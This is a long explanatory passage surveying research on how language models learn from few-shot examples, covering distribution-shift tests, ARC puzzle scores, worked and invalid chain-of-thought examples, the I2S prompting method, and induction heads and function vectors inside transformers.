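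De Wynter made the queries less and less like the examples in five steps, without changing the rule. For instance, the strings of zeros and ones might follow a different pattern, but the question was still whether the number of zeros was even. Accuracy fell as the difference grew. The average slope was −0.4 for prompts that contained only examples and −1.4 for chain-of-thought prompts, which had given the best results on four of the tasks. De Wynter concludes that models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt, including spurious ones, more than the relations that define the task, and that this makes in-context learning a weak form of learning.

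The conclusion is plausible, and it fits the earlier experiments with planted cues, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the study suggests:

- If each slope is the change per step, accuracy fell by less than 2 points between the smallest and largest shift for prompts with only examples, and by about 6 points with a chain of thought. GPT-4o did worst, losing about 11 points with a chain of thought.
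- The definition is demanding. The original theory tests a learner on the same distribution that supplied its examples, so a learner could pass that test and fail de Wynter's.
- Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong. With two examples and no instructions, the average score on the yes-or-no tasks was often around 20%, far below guessing, because many answers were unreadable. Part of the gain from more examples must have come from learning how to write the answer.
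- The older methods trained on 2,000 items, while the language models saw at most 100.

Another result seems to contradict the A-not-B experiments in the previous section, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o resisted the pattern in its examples. When every example had the label "no", GPT-4o's average accuracy was higher than with ordinary examples. De Wynter takes this as a sign that the mix of labels matters little. But GPT-4o's averages with ordinary examples were only 43% to 58%, depending on the type of prompt. Half the test items were yes and half were no, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored about 50%.

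De Wynter did not test reasoning models, but predicts that they would do better on these tasks and still be sensitive to shifts. All four models tested are now old, so their accuracies are of little use for judging current ones. The method would still be worth repeating, because the altered queries keep the rule and change only what the shortcuts can use.

### Puzzles with an unfamiliar rule

The best evidence that language models can learn a rule from a few examples comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. François Chollet introduced the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. The tasks rely only on basic ideas about objects and geometry, and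 each has its own rule.

One task from the public training set turns 3-by-3 grids into 9-by-9 grids. In one of its pairs, shown below, # marks a colored cell and a dot marks a black one.

```
Input:     Output:
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
. . .      . . . . . . . . .
. # .      . # . . . . . # .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . # . # . . .
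           . . . . . . . . .
           . . . . # . . . .
```

The output has nine blocks, one for each cell of the input. A block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is colored and empty if its cell is black. The top left cell is colored, so the top left block is a copy. The solver then gets a new 3 by 3 grid and has to produce all 81 cells of its output.

This differs from the label experiments in two helpful ways. A model can't tell what to do with the new grid without the solved pairs, so it can't solve the task by doing what it would have done without them. With ten colors, there are also 10^81 possible grids of this size, so a lucky guess is practically impossible.

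ARC-AGI-1 has weaknesses of its own. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most of its tasks need only one or two steps, some kinds of transformation recur, and a program with enough computing power can find many of the rules by brute force. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but needs more steps. People spend an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. They can still solve the newer tasks without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, out of the two to ten who tried it.

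Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-2. The first score below comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, and the next two from *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* by ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test. The last is from ARC Prize's July 2026 results for the GPT-5.6 series.

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Winner of the public competition | 24% |
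| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |

ARC Prize keeps the tasks behind its official scores out of public view to reduce the risk that developers train on them. If this has worked even roughly, a score of 92.5% can't come from remembered answers. It is very hard to explain without some ability to find a rule from a few pairs and apply it to a new grid. De Wynter's results and the early label studies come from models that were far less capable of this.

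The newest version of the test replaces solved pairs with unfamiliar game-like environments, where a model learns the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports a score of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is still in-context learning, though not few-shot prompting in the usual sense.

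### Right answers from unintended rules

ARC puzzles can have shortcuts too. If the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, but that shape is red in every solved pair and in the query, then "remove the red shape" also gives the correct grid. The official ARC score would count that answer as a success.

One way to look for unintended rules is to ask the model what rule it used. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger and colleagues did this with o3 and other reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around ideas such as "inside" and "above". When the models received the grids as text, the best of them gave about as many correct outputs as people. But their rules often relied on superficial features that happened to fit, and matched the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. Accuracy alone would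 therefore have overstated how similar the models were to people.

When the models received the grids as images, their outputs were much worse, but a good share of their rules still captured the intended idea. A model that produces a wrong grid may therefore have understood the rule and made a mistake in applying it.

Li and colleagues came to a similar view of earlier models in *MIRAGE*, a 2024 study with computer-generated rules. Models often gave the right output for a new case without being able to state the correct rule. They did best when one of the examples closely resembled the query, which suggests that they were adapting the nearest example. If the rule is to move the last number in a list to the front, and one example turns 4, 8, 3 into 3, 4, 8, a model can answer the query 4, 8, 2 by copying the example's output and replacing the 3 with a 2. It would be right without having learned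 the general rule, and it might fail on a longer list with no similar example.

The rule a model states is imperfect evidence of how it solved a puzzle. It might solve the puzzle one way and describe another, like the models that favored option (A) without mentioning the pattern. People can also do things they can't put into words.

Some solvers write their rule as a program, which can at least be run on other grids. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system from the company Poetiq that has GPT-5.2 write code for each task, then runs the code and corrects errors. Checking a program against the solved pairs eliminates rules that don't fit them, but it can't separate "remove the smallest" from "remove the red", because both programs pass.

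### Practice on similar puzzles

Keeping the test tasks secret prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but a developer can still train the model on the public tasks and on thousands of new ones in the same style. The hidden tasks would still be new to the model, but many of the operations they require would be familiar, such as copying a pattern, filling an enclosed area or continuing a line until it meets an obstacle.

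Such practice changes the prior probabilities in the Bayesian formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 rules fit the solved pairs of some task. A solver with no preference among them would choose the intended rule one time in 1,000. If practice has taught another solver the 50 kinds of rule that designers of these puzzles like to use, and only one of the 50 fits the pairs, this solver finds the intended rule every time from the same examples. This is closer to task recognition than one would infer from its score, because the examples only have to pick out one rule from a short list.

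That is fair, and people do something similar. They bring a lifetime of experience with objects, shapes and symmetry, as ARC's designers assumed. Nobody could infer a rule from three examples without preferring some rules to others. But experience with objects helps with many problems outside ARC, while knowledge of what puzzle designers like may help only with ARC. A critic made a similar objection to Poetiq's solver, and the company replied that the solver is specialized but the broader system behind it is meant for general use.

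Hard puzzles usually combine several operations, so a solver that knows them all still has to find the right combination. If there are 50 operations and a task needs three of them in order, there are 50³ = 125,000 possible sequences. Choosing the right one from a few pairs of grids takes substantial inference. A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore good evidence that a model can combine familiar operations in new ways, but much weaker evidence that it can learn a new one.

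An experimenter could measure the effect of practice by writing puzzles that use the same grids but unusual steps, and that people with no training find about as easy as the ordinary tasks. If a model did equally well on both sets, practice on the usual steps could not explain its score. A much lower score on the unusual puzzles would suggest the model had relied on knowing what kind of rule to expect.

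## Worked solutions as examples

When a solved bat-and-ball problem gives only the answer, that answer could have come from algebra or from the rule "subtract and halve". A worked solution that writes out the equation, such as x + (x + 10) = 13, shows where the answer comes from and gives a model a method to adapt when the next problem needs a different equation. If few-shot examples can convey a method, worked solutions should do it better than bare answers.

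Whether a worked solution teaches a model to reason depends on how the model uses the steps. It may follow them as a method, or it may learn only that some working should come before the answer, and then use a method from its training. It may also copy the steps and swap in new numbers, which is still a shortcut, though a longer one.

### Examples with wrong steps

If a model learns its method from the steps in worked examples, wrong steps should lead it to wrong answers. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. They replaced the reasoning in Wei and colleagues' worked examples with nonsense but kept the questions and final answers.

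In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number with no basis in the problem, to conclude that 39 are left.

Other tests used examples with the numbers and wording of the steps shuffled, and examples with numbers and wording unrelated to the question.

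| Steps in the examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| Correct | 48.5% |
| Invalid | 39.5% |
| Shuffled | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant to the question | 11.0% |

When the model got a problem right after the invalid examples, the steps it wrote were almost always valid. Wang and colleagues conclude that the examples may mainly show what form the output should take, and that the model had already acquired much of its reasoning ability in training. This would be task recognition, in the terms of the previous section.

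The invalid steps did more damage than the paper's summary suggests. In it, Wang and colleagues say the model kept over 80% of its performance, because it got 39.5% of problems right with invalid steps and 48.5% with correct ones. But it got 15.4% right without any steps, so invalid steps added 24.1 points, or 73% of the 33.1 points that correct steps added. Wang and colleagues also think a systematic difference between the two prompts is unlikely, but their counts suggest there is one. Of the 196 problems the model got right with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with correct steps and 62 with invalid steps, a split that is very unlikely to be chance.

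The model did worse with irrelevant steps than with no steps at all. So the content of the steps does matter, at least in showing the model that steps should be about the question.

Shuffling did far less harm to a newer model. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Chain*, changed the order of the sentences in worked examples for gpt-3.5-turbo. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.60% to 74.22%, a difference of five problems out of 1,319. Across eleven datasets, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 2.9, and accuracy rose on five. The newer model may cope better with disorder, but the shuffling was also milder, because it moved whole sentences instead of scrambling the numbers and wording separately.

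Ding and colleagues say this result casts doubt on the effectiveness of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which seems too strong. On GSM8K, the same model got 32.68% right without examples, and adding them more than doubled its score, whatever order their sentences were in. The prompt without examples ended with "The answer is", which encourages the model to answer straight away. The examples probably helped so much because they got the model to write out its steps first. The result casts doubt on how much the sentence order matters, and it fits the idea that the steps serve as a format.

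It doesn't prove that idea, because both models could probably already do this kind of arithmetic. A student who knows how to add and subtract chocolates will still get the answer after a garbled lesson, but that doesn't mean the student couldn't learn from a clear one. The models may also have treated the faulty steps as mistakes. And a shuffled solution still contains every step, so a capable model could put them back in order. A better test would use a task that the model can't do without the examples.

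### Stacking blocks

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found such a task in Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which the solver moves one block at a time to turn a starting arrangement into a goal arrangement. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and put the others on it in turn. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 such problems, while a conventional planning program solves all of them.

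They then wrote worked examples that varied in how general the method was. The most general examples explained what makes a plan correct and checked every move, a method that would suit any planning problem. Another kind took every stack apart and rebuilt the blocks in the right order, which works for any Blocksworld problem. The narrower "stacking" examples only built a stack from blocks already on the table. The results table shows how GPT-4 did on the simplest version.

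| Prompt | Correct plans |
|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% |
| Solved Blocksworld problems without steps | 6.1% |
| Steps that check every move | 6.9% |
| Steps that take everything apart and rebuild it | 51.3% |
| Steps that build a single stack | 59.3% |

The solved problems without steps already showed GPT-4 what a plan looks like but barely helped, so the rise to over 50% with worked steps can't come from the plan's format alone. This is much better evidence of learning from worked examples than GSM8K is.

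Stechly and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that only the most specific prompt came near the full improvement. GPT-4's results don't really support this, since the take-apart-and-rebuild examples improved its score by 47.5 points, compared with 55.5 for the stacking examples. The same general method raised GPT-4 Turbo from 19.1% to 37.1% and Claude 3 Opus from 10.0% to 37.1%. However, when Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on the whole range of problems its method covers, they found a meaningful improvement only for the narrowest range. So the general method seems to have helped mostly when the problem was easy.

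Their tests with taller stacks provide stronger evidence. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, while the queries required stacks of three to twenty. Accuracy fell steeply once the stacks were taller than those in the examples, although the method is the same for any height. They found a similar decline when they gave GPT-4 Turbo longer versions of three tasks from earlier chain-of-thought research, including joining the last letters of a list of words.

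Accuracy would fall somewhat on taller stacks even if the model had learned the method but occasionally made mistakes in applying it. Suppose it places each block correctly 95% of the time. A stack of three needs two placements, so the model succeeds in 0.95² ≈ 90% of cases. A stack of twenty needs nineteen, so it succeeds in only 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38%.

An experimenter could tell slips from a failure to learn by counting the errors at each height in the stack. If the error rate is about the same at every height, the model is using the method carelessly. If it jumps after the third block, the model has learned only how to build the stacks in the examples. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) partly supports both readings. It reports that leading models copied the style of worked planning examples but often failed to reach a correct solution, and that they lost track of where the blocks were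 as a plan went on.

### Reciting a sonnet before the answer

Writing out steps can make a model do worse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles in which one rule turns every input into its output, including ARC. The examples contained only inputs and outputs, and the models either answered immediately or wrote out their reasoning first. They scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average when they answered immediately. On MiniARC, a set of smaller grid puzzles, they averaged 17.1% when they answered immediately and 10.4% when they reasoned first. On the two datasets where the number of examples could vary, the gap grew as that number increased from 3 to 15.

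One possible reason is that the written reasoning puts distance between the examples and the answer. To test this, Zheng and colleagues had six models write filler before answering. The models recited one, two, four or eight of Shakespeare's sonnets, or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer.

A second experiment removed the conclusion from the reasoning a model had written and put the rest before the examples. The model then saw the same reasoning but could answer right after the examples and the query. Accuracy improved considerably, which also suggests that distance matters.

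Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the models still did worse with the reasoning in front than with no reasoning. On two of the datasets, real reasoning even did more harm than the filler sonnets, which don't help solve a grid puzzle but also don't lead the model to a wrong rule.

The models' written rules were often wrong. The models were better at applying a rule the researchers supplied than at finding it from the examples. In one puzzle, the rule was to keep everything after the first zero in a list, so the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 becomes 53, 40, 93. Llama-3.1-405B wrote that the rule was to keep each number that is smaller than the one before it, with an exception for zeros. The program it wrote for this rule would have returned 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model then gave the correct answer.

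This happened repeatedly. On MiniSCAN, where the models translate made-up words, they gave the right answer after writing out their reasoning in 16.65% of cases, but could both find the rule and apply it correctly in only 5.32%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on both the written reasoning and an unwritten response to the examples, like the one that produces an immediate answer. Among the right answers with written reasoning, the stated rule was wrong and the immediate answer right 7.5 times as often as the reverse on number lists, and 3.6 times as often on MiniSCAN. This makes their explanation plausible, though a right answer both with and without written reasoning doesn't prove that the same process produced it.

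Early reasoning models had the same problem. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% with its long reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 26.5% with immediate answers. It is now hard to believe that long reasoning doesn't help on puzzles of this type, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, as described in the previous section. But the experiments with filler and wrong rules still explain why written steps could hurt a model that was poor at finding the rule.

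### An example whose method no longer works

A worked solution is most likely to mislead a model when the new problem looks like the solved one but needs a different method. The altered competition problems in *MATH-Perturb*, described in the first section, can be used to test this, with the original problem and its solution as the example.

The set contains 279 problems altered so that the original method no longer works. Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on them, including two early reasoning models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All did significantly worse than on the originals, with drops of 10% to 25%. The alterations also make the problems somewhat more complex, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), so part of the drop may be due to difficulty. But models also used the original method where it no longer applied, as the first section described, and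 seeing the original solution could make this worse.

In the seating problem, the same example can help or hurt. A model can get most of its solution from the example by taking the original answer of 1/12 and multiplying it by 2/6, the share of orders that meet the new condition, to get 1/36. But if it stops where the example stops, it will wrongly answer 1/12.

If the example corrects some answers and makes as many others wrong, overall accuracy stays the same, so only a query-by-query comparison would reveal the effect.

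An ordinary example can also make a model fail problems it would otherwise have solved. *What Makes In-context Learning Effective for Mathematical Reasoning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama3-8B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 with one example and with none. With the example, the models failed 1.83% to 34.96% of the problems they had solved without it, depending on the model and dataset. Those figures overstate the harm, because the models would also have failed some of these problems on a second attempt without the example. But ChatGPT's overall accuracy on competition problems also fell when it received an example, and counting only problems it had already solved can't explain that drop.

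### An irrelevant detail that examples don't remove

Sometimes the examples show the right method, but the model doesn't use it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) includes GSM-NoOp, a set of school problems, each with an extra detail that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In the apple problem from the first section, such a detail might be that 4 of the 23 apples are smaller than the rest. The answer is still 23 − 20 + 6 = 9, but a model that subtracts the small apples will answer 5. Details like this made models much less accurate.

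The researchers tried to fix this with two kinds of prompt, each containing eight worked examples. One kind used the same question eight times with different numbers and without the extra detail. The other used eight different questions, each with its own irrelevant detail. Neither kind restored the lost accuracy, even though the second should have taught the models to ignore such details.

With the first kind of prompt, a model that repeated the steps from the examples and replaced the numbers would have got the right answer without identifying the irrelevant detail. So the models that failed did not copy the steps closely enough. Some models that were worse at ordinary problems did much better with these examples, possibly by copying, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of understanding.

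The errors probably come from the query and the models' training, as with the misleading word groups from *Only Connect*. In most school problems, every number matters, so training on them would favor using them all. Eight examples were apparently not enough to change that tendency in models from 2024.

### Worked solutions for reasoning models

Reasoning models write long solutions without being shown how, and developers have discouraged adding examples. According to *From Harm to Help*, DeepSeek worried that the usual few-shot prompts might hurt such models and tested R1 without them, and OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models recommends against chain-of-thought prompts.

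The examples may have been the problem. People wrote the usual examples for much weaker models, and a reasoning model that imitates a four-line solution may do worse than it would on its own. *From Harm to Help* therefore used much better examples. These were long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, chosen from a collection of 114,000 because their questions most resembled the query. The paper tested three small Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions.

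All five models did worse with examples than without. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one example lowered it by 1% to 5% and three by 4% to 8%. The 32-billion-parameter model also got worse as the number of examples grew. The two DeepSeek models were trained on solutions just like these, so an unfamiliar style can't explain their losses.

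Length could explain part of the drops. The R1 solutions chosen for AIME problems averaged about 6,100 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, plus about 750 for the final write-up. Three such examples take up almost 21,000 tokens. The models could handle up to 32,000 in total, leaving roughly 11,000 for their own work on a hard competition problem, and some may have run out of space. Even with enough space, that much text might distract a model, as the sonnets did. Testing the models with three equally long solutions to unrelated problems would have shown how much of the drop came from length.

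The researchers also read the models' solutions and describe two kinds of error. In "semantic misleading", the model mistakes the query for the same problem as the example because the wording is similar, and copies steps that don't apply. In "strategy transfer failure", the example contains a useful strategy, but the model doesn't extract it or applies it wrongly.

#### The digits 1–8

Their main illustration of copying uses two problems about the digits 1–8. In the example, the task is to find two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and the solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The query is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit once and are divisible by 22. The model borrowed the split and concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must each add up to 18.

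The conclusion is correct, although *From Harm to Help* treats this as a misapplied rule. A number is divisible by 11 when the difference between those two sums is a multiple of 11. The digits 1–8 add up to 36, so the difference must be even, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Both sums must therefore be 18. The model was wrong to take this from the example without deriving it, and it ignored the other requirement, that the last digit be even.

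The step is correct but the reason for it is bad, and a different query would expose this. Suppose the number has to be divisible by 18 instead of 22. It must then be even, and its digits must add up to a multiple of 9. The digits always add up to 36, so any order with an even last digit works, which gives 4 × 7! = 20,160 numbers. A solver that required an even last digit but also still required two sums of 18 would count only 2,304, which is the right answer for 22.

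#### Sixteen chairs

The illustration of a failed transfer is more convincing. The example lists every pair of neighbors that a solution must avoid. In the query, chairs are chosen from a row of 16, and no chosen chair may have chosen chairs on both sides. The useful strategy is to list what the rule forbids, which here is any three chosen chairs in a row. The model skipped the list and assumed, as in the example, that no two chosen chairs could be next to each other. With eight people, the wrong rule allows only 9 choices of chairs, while the right one allows 2,907.

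In one physics example, the worked solution finds how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. It calculates the particle's lifetime at rest, lengthens it to account for time dilation (a moving particle lives longer as measured in the laboratory), and multiplies by the speed. The query needed the same three steps, but the model left out the time dilation, so the distance it gave was too short.

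These cases illustrate the two kinds of error, but they don't show how much of the drop in accuracy each kind caused. They also don't show that the example caused every error, since a model could easily misread the rule about the chairs without having seen any example.

### Keeping a model from copying

The simplest remedy in *From Harm to Help* is to remove the example before the model answers. The model writes its reasoning with the example in the prompt, then answers from only the query and that reasoning. This worked better than leaving the example in place but worse than giving no example, probably because the reasoning still contains anything the model copied from the example.

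The full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), hides the worked solution earlier. The model compares the example question with the query and lists their similarities and differences. It then extracts strategies from the example that could help with the query. Finally, it solves the query using those notes but without the example's solution. A longer version, I2S+, has the model criticize and revise its reasoning up to three times.

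The next table gives the results on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show a method that uses no examples, in which the model solves each problem 3 or 32 times and the most frequent answer becomes final.

| Model | No examples | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |
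| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |

I2S turned a loss into a gain for all three models. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained even more, rising from 34% to 48%, but o1-mini gained only 2.7 points.

It is less clear whether the models learned anything from the examples. I2S makes a model process the query three times, so the vote of 3 is the fairest comparison in the table. I2S was ahead of it by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so over five runs this is two to four answers out of 150. The vote of 32, which needs about as much computation as I2S+, beat I2S+ on all three models. On GPQA, the results were mixed, with I2S+ ahead by 2.7 points on the 14-billion-parameter model. Another method without examples, in which the model only criticizes and revises its own solution, scored 56.7% on AIME with that model, more than I2S. Much of the improvement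 could therefore come from extra work on the query. Running the I2S stages with an unrelated example would help settle this.

Another approach is to choose examples more carefully. Liu and colleagues, who ran the one-example comparison on competition problems, propose a method that prefers examples that are close to the query in the model's internal representation and that the model can already solve reliably. When examples don't seem suitable, the method rejects them and the model solves the problem without any. They report consistent improvements on three mathematical benchmarks with two models. Their proof in favor of these criteria relies on a simplified version of the calculation inside a language model, so the test results are stronger support for the method.

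Choosing examples by similarity is risky because problems that look alike, such as two about the digits 1–8, can need different methods. The examples in *From Harm to Help* were also the closest available, and their similar wording seems to have misled the models. Ideally, an example would share the query's method but look quite different, so that the model couldn't copy the details.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*. They gave models worked examples from one kind of reasoning task and queries from another, such as logical proofs before puzzles about the order of objects. Small models often got worse. Proofs chosen because they shared words with the puzzle lowered the accuracy of Gemma3-4B by 19 points, but raised that of the larger Gemma3-27B by 9. Proofs chosen for similar meaning raised the larger model's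 accuracy by 12 points, from 77.7% to 90.0%. So worked examples from a different task don't always harm capable models.

According to the study, the structure of the reasoning in the examples produced such gains by leading the model to fill in a step it would otherwise have skipped. But the gains hardly depended on which structure the examples had. With examples chosen for similar meaning, three different sets of logic problems improved Gemma3-27B's accuracy on the ordering puzzles by 8 to 12 points, and school arithmetic improved it by 8. School arithmetic has little in common with working out which book is third from the left, except that a careful solver writes down every step, so the examples may have done little more than prompt the model to do the same. Replacing the steps in the examples with invalid ones, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the gains depend on valid logic.

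## What happens inside the model

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and the steps they write out may not show those reasons. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look at the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes.

Modern language models are transformers, which process a prompt in a series of layers. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers called a vector, and each layer updates the vector by adding another one to it. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the model's prediction of the next token. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. A head gives each earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. Information from the examples can reach the query only through these heads.

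### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Suppose a text mentions Ada Byron and later reaches "Ada" again:

1. In an earlier layer, another head has added to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "Byron" therefore includes the information that "Ada" came just before.
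2. At the second "Ada", the induction head searches for a vector with that record, finds "Byron" and makes "Byron" more likely as the next word.

This requires no knowledge of who Ada Byron was, and it works just as well on nonsense. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, therefore used random tokens to identify induction heads. They gave models 50 random tokens, then the same 50 again, and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time.

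Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. In small models, the heads appeared during training at the same time as the models became better at using earlier text. Removing the heads (ablation) made the models worse at it.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure covers any use of earlier text, whether or not it contains solved examples. Oddly, removing most of the heads other than induction heads seemed to increase it. The paper suggests that when removing heads damages ordinary prediction, there are more tokens that the earlier text can help with.

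### Function vectors

A model may also compress the task shown in the examples into a single vector, which it uses when it reaches the query. Two groups found such vectors independently in 2023. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called them task vectors, and Todd, Li and colleagues called them function vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

Todd and colleagues found them by moving numbers from one prompt to another. For the task of giving a word's opposite, the procedure was:

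1. Run the model on prompts with examples such as hot → cold and big → small, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" and the model can no longer infer the task from them.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
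4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, then choose the heads with the largest average effect. The sum of their average outputs on one task is that task's function vector.

For GPT-J, which has six billion parameters, they used only ten of the 448 heads. They then added the function vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translations.

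| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The figures include only queries that the model could answer after ten ordinary examples, so they show how much of its few-shot ability the vector restored. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of x in 0.3% of cases without the vector and 67.7% with it.

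This is strong evidence that the vector causes the model to do the task. The vector can't simply contain the answer, because it comes from prompts about other words. It also had much less effect in the late layers, which suggests that the layers after it compute the answer. GPT-J had already learned many opposites in training, though, so this may only be task recognition.

### Which heads drive few-shot accuracy

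Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with up to seven billion parameters. They ranked every attention head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the function-vector heads also tended to be good at induction, typically scoring higher on it than about 90% of all heads.

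This correlation could mislead an experimenter, since removing the best induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy considerably, while removing induction heads made little difference. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as much damage as removing random heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more in all but the smallest models. The two studies measured different abilities, so they conflict less than they seem to.

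The mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

All these models are small and old, and the tasks are simple. The finding may not apply to a long worked solution, where a model could copy whole phrases from an example.

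Which heads researchers identify as function-vector heads also depends on their method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) chose heads by how far their outputs depart from a predicted average. On one task, only two of its ten heads were also selected by Todd and colleagues' method, which chose ten as well, yet the best vector from each set scored 0.40. So it is safer to say that such vectors exist than that one particular set of heads produces them.

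Function vectors also contain more than the relation in the examples. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for seven relations from four Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The vector for a relation such as "opposite" was almost completely different when the examples were multiple-choice questions instead of open-ended ones. Other attention heads represented the relation similarly in every format, but they were mostly not the heads that drove the answers. In each model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common.

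They then tested the vectors on prompts with three examples of opposites followed by two English-to-French translations. When the query was "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49%, and "sweet" only 2%. Adding the vector for opposites from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The heads with the most influence on few-shot answers evidently encoded the format of the examples as well as the relation.

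### How either mechanism could produce a shortcut

The prompt below is an invented illustration, not an experiment. It has two solved problems and an altered query.

> 2 machines make 2 toys. Time: 7 minutes. 5 machines make 5 toys. Time: 7 minutes.
>
> 3 machines make 3 toys. Time: 8 minutes. 6 machines make 6 toys. Time: 8 minutes.
>
> 4 machines make 4 toys. Time: 9 minutes. 4 machines make 12 toys. Time:

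In the query, the same four machines have to make three toys each, which takes 3 × 9 = 27 minutes. The shortcut from the earlier machine problems, repeating the stated time, gives 9.

An induction head could produce this answer by copying. The prompt ends with "Time:", which has already occurred five times, followed in turn by 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. If the head gives the most weight to the most recent occurrence, it makes 9 more likely. The same copying gives the right answer in both examples.

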